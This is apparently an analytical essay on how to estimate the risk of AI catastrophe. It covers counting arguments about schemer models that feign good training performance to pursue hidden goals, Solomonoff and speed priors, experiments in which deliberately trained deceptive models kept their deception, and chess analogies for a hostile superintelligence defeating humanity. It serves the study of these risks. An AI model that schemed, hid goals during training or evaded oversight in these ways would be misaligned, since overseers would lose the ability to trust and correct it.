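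Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that scores well without scheming must want something specific, such as the coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. But a schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, and still have a reason to collect coins now so that it can pursue that goal later. According to what Carlsmith calls the *strict counting argument*, there are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among the possible models that score well, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

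Carlsmith doesn't accept the strict version, because training might favour one kind of model over another. If you don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican or Chinese food, you can't conclude that he ate Chinese food just because his area has ten times as many Chinese restaurants as Mexican ones. Similarly, manufacturers routinely build cars even though almost every arrangement of the parts fails to make one.

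He uses an invented number to illustrate how strongly training can select among goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the range of remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to overcome this ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

He does find what he calls the *hazy counting argument* persuasive. A model could become a schemer in many ways and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training will avoid schemers. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal" and suspects it may persuade him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

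The number of possible goals still matters in the hazy version of the counting argument. A model might do well in training because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but Carlsmith wouldn't give that possibility much weight just because nobody had ruled it out. Scheming seems more robust to him because many different goals would lead to it.

His overall credence that standard training methods would produce a schemer is about 25%, assuming the model pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. This figure also reflects reasons to doubt that training would produce a schemer, such as the effort a schemer has to spend working out how to serve its hidden goal, which might hurt its performance in training.

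### The same argument about overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) try to discredit both versions with a parody about overfitting. A neural network *overfits* when it gives the right answers on its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that succeeds on new examples has to compute something fairly specific, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything outside its training set. There are therefore many more ways to overfit, so by the parody's reasoning we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

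They apply this to an experiment in which researchers trained a network to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every problem is:

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

The researchers trained the network on 992 problems. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 possible assignments of answers fit that training data perfectly. Only around one in 10^185,000,000 of these gets more than half of the other problems right, yet the network learned to add numbers it had not seen.

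Belrose and Pope also consider whether bad networks might be impossible to represent. They cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the training examples almost perfectly but do no better than chance on others. Many of these bad networks were close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training could reach bad networks but reliably avoids them.

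Philosophers have long known of a similar problem with induction. Schwarz imagines a population of 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. If every raven is either black or white and we give equal credence to every possible colouring of the 900 we haven't seen, the probability that they are all black is one in 2⁹⁰⁰. Worse, seeing one raven gives us no evidence about the colour of the next, so people who spread their credence evenly over very detailed possibilities like these can't learn from experience.

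If an AI system's goals explain its behaviour, Huemer's restriction might let us count goals without counting behaviours, and the parody would no longer apply to the argument about goals. Belrose and Pope reply that goals aren't basic in this way. In their view, a network learns many context-dependent habits, and people describe some of the resulting patterns as goals. They doubt that training would produce a separate component that holds one goal and could just as easily hold any other, because such a general-purpose system takes a lot of resources to maintain.

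They conclude that the probability of AI systems becoming schemers without anyone intending it is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to counting arguments doesn't justify so low a figure, because refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare. To show that, they need evidence that training works against schemers, and they offer some briefly. For example, they say that neural networks behave like collections of shallow networks, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. This is less reassuring about current systems, which can write out their reasoning at length.

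### What the parody proves

Carlsmith answered that the parody's conclusion is false, but that this doesn't make its reasoning bad. Someone who knew nothing about how training works should have given overfitting substantial credence. She would have been wrong, as people who reason sensibly from little evidence often are.

Carlsmith extends the story about Bob. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that he played golf last week. A guess based on the number of venues would have been wrong. But if the city also has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, Carlsmith still thinks it reasonable to give a substantial probability to Bob having eaten Chinese food on Saturday.

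He also asks what his critics would use instead of indifference. If we know only that one of a town's 1,000 inhabitants is a murderer, most of us would give each inhabitant a probability of about 1/1,000 of being the murderer. We would do this even though towns, unlike dice, aren't designed to make each outcome equally likely.

This defence is right about the starting point, but the experiments on overfitting should still make us rely less on counts. They show that training can favour a tiny minority of the possible networks by an enormous margin. Carlsmith accepts that such evidence could count against scheming if we knew which property training favours and that schemers lack it. If training favours networks that do well on new problems, the evidence may not count against scheming, because a capable schemer would also do well on them while it waited for its chance. The addition experiment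 doesn't show whether a network gives good answers for the reasons we want.

A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay cites a more directly relevant experiment, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right rather than to the coin. But when they placed the coin randomly in a few per cent of the training games, the system learned to pursue it. Training can therefore instil the wrong goal when the examples don't distinguish it from the right one, and a few better examples can sometimes correct this. However, a small game-playing system couldn't scheme, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same correction would work on a system that could recognise the test.

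### Does it matter how we measure the possible goals?

In May 2026, a critic of counting arguments compared them with Bertrand's problem. Just as we can describe a chord by its endpoints or its midpoint, we can describe an AI system by its parameters, its behaviour or its goals. Probability spread evenly over one of these may be spread very unevenly over another. We need to know about the process that produces an AI system to say what a "random" one would want.

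One reader replied that the choice of measure hardly matters, because almost any measure of possible goals will give friendly ones a tiny share unless someone deliberately builds human values into it. The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments, since it relies on most possible measures agreeing.

We can sometimes draw a conclusion without choosing between probability measures. The three answers to Bertrand's problem are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so they all put the probability at 1/4 or higher. Similarly, if every reasonable measure gave friendly goals less than one chance in a million, a goal drawn at random would probably be unfriendly whichever measure we used.

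But developers don't pick goals at random. The critic's best example is the evolution of legs. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs. Yet evolution has given legs to many intelligent animals, because legs are useful. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that favours AI systems which leave people alive and in control, and we can't find out by counting possible goals.

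The two sides moved closer together. The critic accepted that counts give some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train systems. The reader agreed that almost all the work is finding out how training changes the initial odds.

### What this leaves for the assessor

The argument about goals bears on u only in part. It concerns misalignment, so it says nothing about unlisted forms of misuse or competition, and the assessor has already counted one misalignment route in her 4%. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that developers will build systems of the kind Carlsmith describes. If she also accepts his 25%, scheming alone brings u up to 0.1% as long as a schemer has at least a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by a route not on her list:

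50% × 25% × 0.8% = 0.1%

If she used Belrose and Pope's 0.1% instead of the 25%, scheming would contribute at most 0.05% to u, even if every schemer caused such a catastrophe. Other unlisted developments could still raise u above the threshold, but the dispute about training clearly matters, and she can't resolve it by counting possibilities.

She also can't solve the problem by averaging over different ways of dividing the future. The average of 50%, 20% and 1% is about 24%, but somebody else could average over a different set of divisions, and the principle of indifference doesn't determine which set to use.

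Indifference is more useful for challenging someone who claims that ignorance supports a tiny r. With q at 30%, u is negligible only if r is below about 0.33%. Someone could argue for such a figure on the grounds that people are scattered and resilient, or that earlier inventions did little lasting harm. But merely saying that the future is open doesn't support it, unless they divide the harmless futures into hundreds of possibilities and count catastrophe as one. The same challenge applies to someone who divides up the catastrophes and concludes that r is 96%.

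An assessor who wants a number from the principle therefore needs a reason to prefer one way of dividing the possibilities, or a rule for weighting them unequally. Some defenders of counting arguments favour a rule that gives more weight to goals that a shorter program can specify.

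## Weighting possibilities by simplicity: the Solomonoff prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a rule for weighting every hypothesis that a computer can express. It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, which makes the traditional preference for simple explanations quantitative. If the rule worked as its proponents hope, the assessor's prior wouldn't depend on how she happened to divide the future into scenarios.

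### From programs to probabilities

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains the Solomonoff prior, which treats all data as a string of 0s and 1s, or bits. A *universal Turing machine* is an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. It reads a program, also a string of bits, and prints another string. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a two-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

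The *Solomonoff prior* of a string b adds up a weight for each program ρ that makes the machine print something beginning with b:

λ(b) = Σ 2^(−length of ρ)

The sum covers only minimal programs, so it leaves out any program that adds bits to the end of one that already prints b. A 3-bit program contributes 1/8, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin three times. The prior of b is therefore roughly the chance that a machine reading random coin tosses would print b. A string gets more weight if short programs print it, and also if many programs do.

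Suppose that on some machine only two minimal programs print a string beginning with four zeros. A 3-bit program prints zeros forever, and a 6-bit program prints four zeros and then ones forever. The prior of 0000 is 1/8 + 1/64 = 9/64. The program that prints another zero contributes 8/64 of this, so after four zeros the probability of a fifth is 8/9 (about 89%). On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs contribute to the sum, but the calculation has the same form.

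Strictly speaking, these weights aren't probabilities. Some programs print b and then nothing more, so the weights of b's two possible continuations can add up to less than the weight of b. Rescaling the weights can correct this.

To apply the prior to AI risk, someone would have to encode everything people have observed as one long string and find the programs that reproduce it. The credence in a catastrophe would be the fraction of these programs' total weight that comes from those whose output goes on to describe one.

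### No catch-all for an ideal reasoner

A reasoner who could do this would have no unconceived alternatives among computable hypotheses, because she would have given each of them some weight before seeing any data. In 1800, she would already have given some weight to special relativity, a century before anyone formulated it. The problem of new theories would therefore not arise, and she would need neither a catch-all nor q.

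The convergence theorem for standard Bayesians would also apply to her whenever a computable process generates the data, even if that process involves chance. The remaining gap is that she gives no weight to a world that no program could describe. Nobody has shown that our world is of this kind, but using the prior means assuming that it isn't.

A reasoner who can examine only some of the programs still needs a catch-all for the rest. Suppose the programs she has examined carry 70% of the total weight, and those among them that reproduce the data carry 0.01% of the total. She doesn't know how many of the unexamined programs, which carry the other 30%, also reproduce the data. If none do, she should give all her credence to the examined programs that fit, but if all do, she should give 99.97% of it to the unexamined ones. The restaurant inspector faced the same difficulty in not knowing the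 likelihood of the catch-all.

So the prior describes what it would be like not to need q, but it doesn't help a human assessor choose one.

### What extra detail costs

The prior is more useful for deciding whether the complexity of catastrophe scenarios is a reason to dismiss them, a question that often confuses discussions of AI risk. Each extra bit in a program halves its weight. A story that specifies which laboratory built the system, how it escaped and what it did next needs many more bits than a vaguer story, so it deserves much less credence.

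Suppose a program of 20 bits is enough to say that some route to catastrophe succeeds, and that another 10 bits would specify which one. Ten bits have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, so there are 1,024 routes with 30-bit programs. Each has a weight of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Together they weigh:

1,024 × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻²⁰

This equals the weight of the 20-bit hypothesis without the last ten bits. It is a mistake to reject each route as too complicated and conclude that catastrophe is improbable, because the routes' weights must be added together. It is also a mistake to become more afraid with each new story, because the stories only divide a weight that was already there.

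If the assessor has written out four of these routes, the other 1,020 hold 99.6% of the weight. The enormous u this seems to imply can't be right for her list, because if her four routes were typical of the 1,024 and had a total probability of 4%, the others would total 1,020%. Either her four are far more probable than most, or there are far fewer than 1,024 comparable routes.

The sum also holds only if all 1,024 settings of the last ten bits lead to a catastrophe. If only eight of them do, the catastrophic routes have 1/128 of the weight of the shorter program. The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes, which can also happen in many detailed ways. To find r, she would need to compare the total weights of the catastrophic and harmless programs, and nobody knows how to calculate either.

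### Which machine decides what is simple?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A task that takes one word in a language with a suitable built-in command may take a hundred lines in another. Different universal machines amount to different languages, so each has its own Solomonoff prior.

On a different machine, the two programs in the earlier example could have their lengths swapped, with 3 bits for four zeros followed by ones and 6 bits for endless zeros. After four zeros, the probability of a fifth would then be 1/9 instead of 8/9. Neth calls such a machine "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which describes things that are green if people have already observed them and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. Most people find "all emeralds are green" simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but a machine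 could have "grue" as one of its basic terms.

If each zero is a year without an AI catastrophe, the two machines lead to different predictions about whether the safe years will continue. The assessor can't justify choosing one machine by calling it natural unless she can say what makes it natural.

The usual reply relies on the *invariance theorem*. If a translator from language B to language A takes c bits, then anything with a program of K bits in B has a program of at most K + c bits in A. Translating in either direction adds at most a fixed number of bits, however long the data become. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that changing the machine therefore changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant.

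This gives only limited reassurance. If c is 10, two priors for the same string can differ by a factor of up to 1,024, and if c is 100, by a factor of up to about 10³⁰. A limit on the number of errors also counts every error equally. If one reasoner makes only a few more mistakes than another over the whole of history, one of those mistakes may still be about whether humanity survives the century.

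### A choice between converging and computing

A stronger form of the reply is that the differences disappear as data accumulate. All Solomonoff priors give some weight to the same possibilities, so by a theorem in Bayesian statistics, the largest disagreement between any two of them almost surely shrinks to zero.

No algorithm can calculate a Solomonoff prior, because none can find the shortest program for every string. The standard answer is to approximate it by searching for a fixed time and using the shortest program found. With more time, the length of that program gets closer to the string's true complexity.

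Neth argues that these two replies undermine each other, using a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any prior that a computer can calculate, Putnam constructs an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The first digit is 0, and each later digit is the opposite of the one that is more likely under the prior, given the digits so far. The prior never gives more than 1/2 to the digit that comes next, so it gives the first eleven digits a probability of at most 1/1,024 and the whole sequence a probability of zero. Yet a simple program can generate the sequence by calculating the prior at each step and writing the less likely digit.

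Every usable approximation therefore gives zero credence to some computable hypothesis, and no amount of evidence can raise that credence. Two approximations may rule out different hypotheses in this way, and then they are not guaranteed to converge. A 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart implies that at least one of them must give a nonzero probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

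A defender of the Solomonoff prior could require that all acceptable approximations have the same blind spots. This would restore convergence, but only by ruling out some computable patterns in advance, and the prior was attractive because it ruled out none. A defender could also say that her real credences follow the ideal prior and she uses approximations only to calculate and report them. Neth doubts that a person or a machine could have such credences, since either can act only on what it can compute.

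Approximations can still be useful despite the dilemma. People who use a similar language and method will often agree, and much of statistics works well with priors that exclude many computable patterns. But an assessor can't defend a particular r by saying it approximates a universal standard, because someone else could approximate another version of that standard and get a very different figure.

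### Can length-weighted counting rescue the argument about schemers?

In their parody argument that neural networks would overfit, Belrose and Pope counted all the ways a network could answer new questions. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that they should instead have counted the infinitely long strings of bits that a machine could read as programs.

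Suppose a hundred bits are enough to specify a line through some data points, while memorising the points takes two hundred. Many different programs memorise the points, because they can give arbitrary answers elsewhere. But the line program needs only its first hundred bits, so the rest can also take any value, and each setting counts as a separate program even though it produces the same line. The line therefore has 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight as memorising, and counting this way correctly predicts that networks will generalise.

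Belrose and Pope offered a second parody, this time of the argument from simplicity. In it, a preference for simplicity should also lead to overfitting, because a network that overfits could do something very simple on new inputs, such as always giving the same answer. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a different rule doesn't seem simple at all. Hubinger's count supports him, since the network would still need all the bits required to memorise the data.

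Hubinger then applies the count to scheming, assuming that aligned and deceptive models need equally long programs for world knowledge and planning ability, and differ only in their goals. The simplest aligned goal takes *a* bits. A deceptive model needs some long-term goal, and specifying that it has one takes *l* bits. Specifying which goal takes another *b* bits, but almost any setting of those bits will do.

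With invented numbers, let a be 30, l be 20 and b be 15. The aligned goal has a weight of 2⁻³⁰, and a particular deceptive goal has a weight of 2⁻³⁵, which is 32 times smaller. But there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, deceptive goals, and their combined weight is 2⁻²⁰, or 1,024 times that of the aligned goal. If l were 35 instead, the aligned goal would outweigh the deceptive ones by 32 to 1. Which side weighs more therefore depends on whether l is smaller than a. Hubinger thinks it is, but accepts that critics could dispute this.

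Belrose answered that weighting programs by length isn't indifference, because it assumes from the start that short programs are more probable. Hubinger replied that he assumed only that each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. He is right about the mathematics, but giving every bit an even chance is only one way to divide the possibilities, just as choosing random endpoints was only one way to draw Bertrand's chords. In a language with a single word for "what humans want", *a* would be small and the argument would fail.

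Her more damaging objection is that training adjusts the numbers inside a network of fixed size and doesn't search through programs of different lengths. She said that if she had to assume the Solomonoff prior, she might agree that it could lead to scheming, but she took this as a reason not to use the prior as a model of real machine learning.

Hubinger didn't claim that the model was accurate. He compared the mathematics to a proof-checker, which catches invalid steps but doesn't test whether the assumptions are true. His argument shows that the parody about overfitting doesn't discredit every kind of counting, but showing that trained networks are likely to scheme would require evidence about l, a and training itself.

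For such evidence, he pointed to experiments in which he and his colleagues deliberately trained models to behave deceptively. Further safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic replied that the researchers had put the deception in the models, so the result was weak evidence about whether deception would arise naturally. Hubinger agreed that his phrase "empirically disprove" was perhaps too strong, but still considered the evidence important.

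### Charging for time as well as length

The Solomonoff prior does not depend on how long a program takes to run. A ten-line program that needs a billion years gets the same weight as a ten-line program that finishes at once. A *speed prior* also penalises slow programs. In a simple version, doubling the running time reduces a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length.

Penalizing computation should make scheming less likely, because a schemer has to work out both what is true and what it should pretend. But if scheming doubles the computation, the penalty is only one bit, and scheming's advantage of 1,024 to 1 in the example falls to 512 to 1. The advantage would disappear only if a schemer used 1,024 times as much computation as an honest model.

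A modest speed penalty therefore can't overcome a large difference in length, although it could decide a close case. It is unclear whether training imposes anything like either penalty. A network of fixed size does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it produces, so training may do little to discourage a strategy that needs slightly more computation but still fits within that limit.

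### Two languages, two probabilities of doom

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, uses the prior's dependence on language to argue against giving a single figure for the risk from AI. Its author calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same figure from the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid hitting Earth is canonical, because everyone can track asteroids and calculate their orbits. The author thinks that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no canonical probability for an AI catastrophe.

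The essay illustrates this with analogies from two well-known writers on AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building a highly capable AI system to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with a parable about people who welcome an approaching asteroid because they think it will make them immortal. The author imagines turning each outlook into a programming language. Futures in which institutions manage the danger have short descriptions in the surgery language, while the asteroid language has short descriptions for futures in which a misaligned system destroys humanity.

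The main theorem divides models of the future into a high-risk cluster and a low-risk cluster. Suppose catastrophe has a probability of 0.9 in the high-risk cluster and 0.01 in the low-risk one, and that the evidence fits both equally well. The asteroid language describes the high-risk cluster more briefly by k bits, and the surgery language describes the low-risk cluster more briefly by k bits. Leaving aside a small remainder for other models, the two totals are:

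asteroid language: (2^k × 0.9 + 0.01) / (2^k + 1)

surgery language: (0.9 + 2^k × 0.01) / (2^k + 1)

| Advantage in bits (k) | Total in the asteroid language | Total in the surgery language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

With a ten-bit difference, each language gives the cluster it describes more simply 1,024 times the weight of the other, and the totals are almost as far apart as they could be. The essay argues that the moderate models in between may not stabilise the average, because the choice of language can make a whole cluster of models simpler at once, shifting the weights of the moderate models along with the rest.

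The invariance theorem limits the disagreement to the combined length of the two translators between the languages. When k is 10, the two languages' odds between the clusters differ by 20 bits, so the translators must total at least 20 bits. Any real translator would be far longer, so the limit allows nearly any disagreement.

The theorem shows what would follow if the languages differed in this way, but not that they do. Nobody has written either outlook as a programming language or measured the lengths of its models, and the author says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky aren't literally running competing simulations. In the paper, Bostrom worked out the best policy for probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99% without defending a particular one. People can also learn each other's concepts. A reasoner who used both languages and gave them equal credence would get a total of about 0.46, but she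 would have to justify weighting them equally.

Suppose the assessor uses the two clusters to estimate r, with q at 30%. With a 10-bit advantage, the asteroid language gives a u of 27% and the surgery language gives 0.3%, both above the 0.1% threshold. Even if the low-risk cluster contained no danger, the surgery language would have to make the high-risk cluster more than eight bits longer than the low-risk cluster to bring u below the threshold. A negligible u would therefore require a fairly strong preference for the low-risk cluster, but a small difference between languages could produce that preference, because eight bits are only enough to store one letter of ordinary text.

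### Does ordinary evidence tell the models apart?

The theorem requires the evidence to fit both clusters about equally well, a condition the author calls *evidential screening*. Even evidence that seems relevant may not bring people closer to agreement. If an AI system discovers many software vulnerabilities, someone using the asteroid language may conclude that its abilities are growing faster than humans can control them, while someone using the surgery language may conclude that the warning will lead governments to act in time. Their estimates then move further apart. The author argues that if such events are common, agreement could come far too late to be useful, or never.

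One commenter objected that the world is full of relevant evidence. He imagined a planet that no meteor had ever struck, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon approaching. They know enough physics to predict the result without a precedent. He said we can likewise learn a great deal about AI from algorithms, economics and politics. People arguing about catastrophe appeal to models of how these things work, and others test those models against further facts. An ideal reasoner with enough patience should be able to resolve the disagreement.

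The author agreed about the meteor, because its observers would already understand the mechanism. With AI, the dispute is about which mechanism operates. Even a lot of evidence helps only if it distinguishes between the rival models, and a reasoner can't create such evidence by thinking longer. If a model that ends in catastrophe and a model that ends safely predict everything seen so far equally well, their relative credence stays at its prior value.

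The reply is correct if there are two such models, but that condition is too easy to meet. Someone could always invent a law of gravity that matches every observation to date but changes next week. Nobody thinks this makes the asteroid estimate arbitrary. Reasonable people dismiss the invented law because they agree it is needlessly complicated, so even a canonical probability depends partly on agreement about simplicity.

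AI differs in that informed people seriously hold both kinds of model. This makes the disagreement harder to dismiss, but it also gives the commenter's point some force. Besides the final outcome, these models predict many things that researchers can investigate now, such as whether training produces hidden goals and whether developers slow down after a warning.

### How informative is a safe record?

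The author goes further and says that people could observe a thousand years of safe AI without resolving the disagreement. Whether this is true depends on when the models predict the danger will come.

Suppose a high-risk model says that AI has a constant 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, which would make one 90% likely within 45 years. Its probability for 50 years without a catastrophe is:

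0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

A model with almost no danger assigns those 50 safe years a probability close to 1, so they would count about 13 to 1 against the constant hazard. Someone who initially favoured the constant hazard by 1,024 to 1 would still favour it by 79 to 1 after 50 safe years. After 200, she should give it less than a 4% chance, and after a thousand it would be practically impossible to believe.

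Like the record of AI incidents, though, a safe half-century is not evidence against a danger that begins only above a level of ability no system has yet reached. The essay's premise holds for that kind of danger but not for danger that has already begun.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the anthropic shadow*, argues against the claim that survivorship biases estimates of catastrophic risk from the historical record. If he is right, survivorship does not support the premise for the constant hazard, and the ratio remains 13 to 1.

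Models with a future threshold matter more, because many people worry about systems much more capable than today's. Long-run convergence doesn't help here, because the observation that would decide between the models may be the catastrophe itself.

### When is a loss permanent?

The essay's second argument is about the definition of existential catastrophe, which writers often take to be the permanent loss of humanity's potential. To estimate the probability of such a catastrophe by simulation, someone needs a procedure for determining whether a simulated future contains one.

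A loss is permanent if there is a time after which recovery never happens, and no finite simulation can confirm that. Suppose the procedure reads the first thousand years of a simulated future and reports a permanent loss. It will misclassify another future that has the same first thousand years but in which people recover during the next thousand. If it instead reports that the loss isn't permanent, it will misclassify a future with the same first thousand years in which people never recover. The same problem arises for any finite number of years.

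The author proves that a procedure can reduce such errors only by becoming more complex. Some of the extra information comes from an infinite string of digits that no program can calculate. Data can't supply it either, because they record only what has happened so far. The author concludes that people must fill the gap with judgement, and that any precise percentage is therefore an illusion.

The conclusion is too strong. The theorem sets a minimum error that roughly halves with each bit added to the procedure. For a 100-bit procedure, the minimum would be around 10⁻³⁰, up to an unknown constant factor. The theorem allows large errors but doesn't show that they must occur.

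The assessor could also avoid the problem by using a finite definition, such as counting disempowerment as permanent if it lasts a thousand years. This threshold is arbitrary, but two thousand years would probably give a similar probability, since people who haven't regained control after a thousand years may have little prospect of doing so in the next thousand. Extinction is even easier to recognise.

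Ordinary disagreements about definitions may matter more. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers whether to judge a catastrophe by what eventually happens or by humanity's prospects at the time, and whether to measure those prospects by lost potential or by lost expected value. An event that leaves a tiny chance of recovery might be a catastrophe under one definition but not another. Two assessors could therefore publish different probabilities of catastrophe while making the same predictions about what will happen.

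### Agreeing beforehand on what to watch for

The essay doesn't recommend giving up on probabilities. When the evidence only narrows a risk to a range, which the economist Charles Manski calls *partial identification*, it recommends looking for evidence that would narrow the range further. It suggests that people with rival estimates agree on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on whether each of them would raise or lower their estimate if it happened. Its example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own.

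Suppose the high-risk models give this event a 50% chance in the next ten years and the low-risk models give it 5%. If it happens, the odds shift by a factor of ten towards the high-risk models. If it doesn't, they shift by a factor of 1.9 towards the low-risk ones, since 95% is 1.9 times 50%. In either case, both sides would update in the same direction, whichever language they started with.

The two sides have to agree on what the event would mean, as well as on the event itself. If one side would treat the acquisition as proof that control was failing and the other as a useful warning, it would leave them as divided as before. They also have to choose an event that isn't tied to a single scenario. Nobody can name a warning sign specific to a scenario that nobody has described, but an AI system might need money, computing power or freedom from oversight in many scenarios.

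## Arguments that predict the outcome without predicting the route

A chess beginner playing a grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat her. If the same reasoning works for a contest between people and a highly capable AI system, an assessor can estimate the chance of catastrophe without listing the ways it could happen. She can then subtract the combined probability of the scenarios she has specified to estimate the probability of those she hasn't.

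### Losing to Stockfish

The best-known version of the argument is in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), a book about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, explains the reasoning using the chess program Stockfish. Only someone who played at least as well as Stockfish could predict its moves, but anybody can predict that it will win. Similarly, as an AI system becomes more capable in the real world, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering towards.

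Chess players can put numbers on such predictions. Under the Elo rating system, if d is the gap between two players' ratings, the weaker player's expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, a rating of 2853 and the chess engine Stockfish 14 a rating of 3549. The 696-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of about 1.8% against Stockfish. titotal's own chance would be 1 in 24,000 against Carlsen and roughly 1 in 1.3 million against Stockfish, although the rating formula is crude for gaps this large. These figures can be calculated from the ratings without predicting any moves.

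### From chess to a credence

Let s be the assessor's credence that a hostile AI system far more capable than people will exist this century. "Hostile" here means that the system is pursuing something it can get only if people permanently lose control of their future. Let w be her credence that it prevails if it exists. Then:

risk from hostile systems = s × w

This covers every route such a system could take, including ones no human could think of. If s is 10% and w is 50%, the risk is 5%. The assessor has already given 2% to the misalignment route she wrote out. If a hostile system of this kind causes every case of that route, the other 3% belongs to u. With q at 30%, r must then be at least 10%.

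Because the written route is one of the ways a hostile system could prevail, s × w is at least 2%. For the unwritten routes to add less than 0.1%, the written one would have to account for more than 95% of the total. That would be like being 95% sure of the exact line of play Stockfish will use to beat you. Anyone who accepts the 2% therefore has good reason to think u is nonnegligible.

But the argument doesn't support the 2%. A sceptic who puts s × w at 0.01% can agree that nearly all of this risk lies in routes nobody has foreseen, and her u from hostile systems will still be negligible. The chess argument is good evidence that most of the danger from such systems is unlisted, but the size of that danger depends on s and w, which need separate arguments.

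### How much is the world like chess?

Chess players can tell that Stockfish is stronger from its results, which its rating summarises. No similar record exists for contests between humanity and hostile AI systems. The assessor could avoid this problem by defining "far more capable" as "able to defeat us", which would make w nearly 100%. But s would then be her credence that a system able to defeat humanity will exist, so all the uncertainty would move to s. If she means only that the system is far better than people at science, programming and planning, s is easier to estimate, but w is no longer close to 100%. The argument looks stronger than it is if she uses the weaker definition to estimate s and the stronger one to estimate w.

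The rules of chess also fix each side's goal in advance. The post *chess bots do not have goals* objects that a program trained to win in a narrow domain won't necessarily try to win in the real world. One reader replied that the worry is about a superintelligence that would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is within the rules of chess. The reply explains the analogy but doesn't show that such a system's goals would conflict with ours, as opposing players' goals do in chess. A superintelligence might reliably reach an outcome that leaves people in control, so the assessor has to estimate hostility separately, as part of s.

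Another difference is that chess players start with equal forces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that the chess program AlphaZero was superhuman only from equal positions. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. On those figures, a handicap of a little over three pawns would bring AlphaZero down to Carlsen's level. In a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the territory, factories and weapons. Nobody knows how large a handicap this would be for the AI, and people's advantage will shrink if they hand over control of companies and infrastructure to AI systems.

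The stronger side can also win despite having weaknesses. AlphaZero lost 24 of its 1,200 games against Stockfish. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* discusses fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely behind a barrier. Stockfish can misjudge them, but it still beats every human. Finding blind spots in an AI system is therefore only weak evidence that people could defeat it.

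How much intelligence helps depends on the contest. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen describes three barriers that even a superintelligence would face. Some problems may be too hard for it to solve. Some discoveries need expensive equipment, such as the huge accelerator physicists built to find the Higgs boson. Others need experiments, because no amount of thought could reveal that human bodies use DNA. Nielsen's definition of superintelligence in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) leaves out games such as noughts and crosses, which people already play about as well as anyone can. A careful adult could hold even a superintelligence to a draw at noughts and crosses, but the chess argument assumes that a struggle for control of the world leaves much more room for skill.

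It probably does, since the rules are so open. Stockfish can only make legal chess moves, but an AI system could persuade people to help it, copy itself or develop new technology. People also have extra options, such as cutting off the power or setting other AI systems to watch it. These differences make w less certain than the result of a game against Stockfish. But if s is 10%, hostile systems contribute less than 0.1% in total only if w is below 1%, and it is hard to see how the differences could justify so low a figure for a system far more capable than people.

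### Routes that specialists missed

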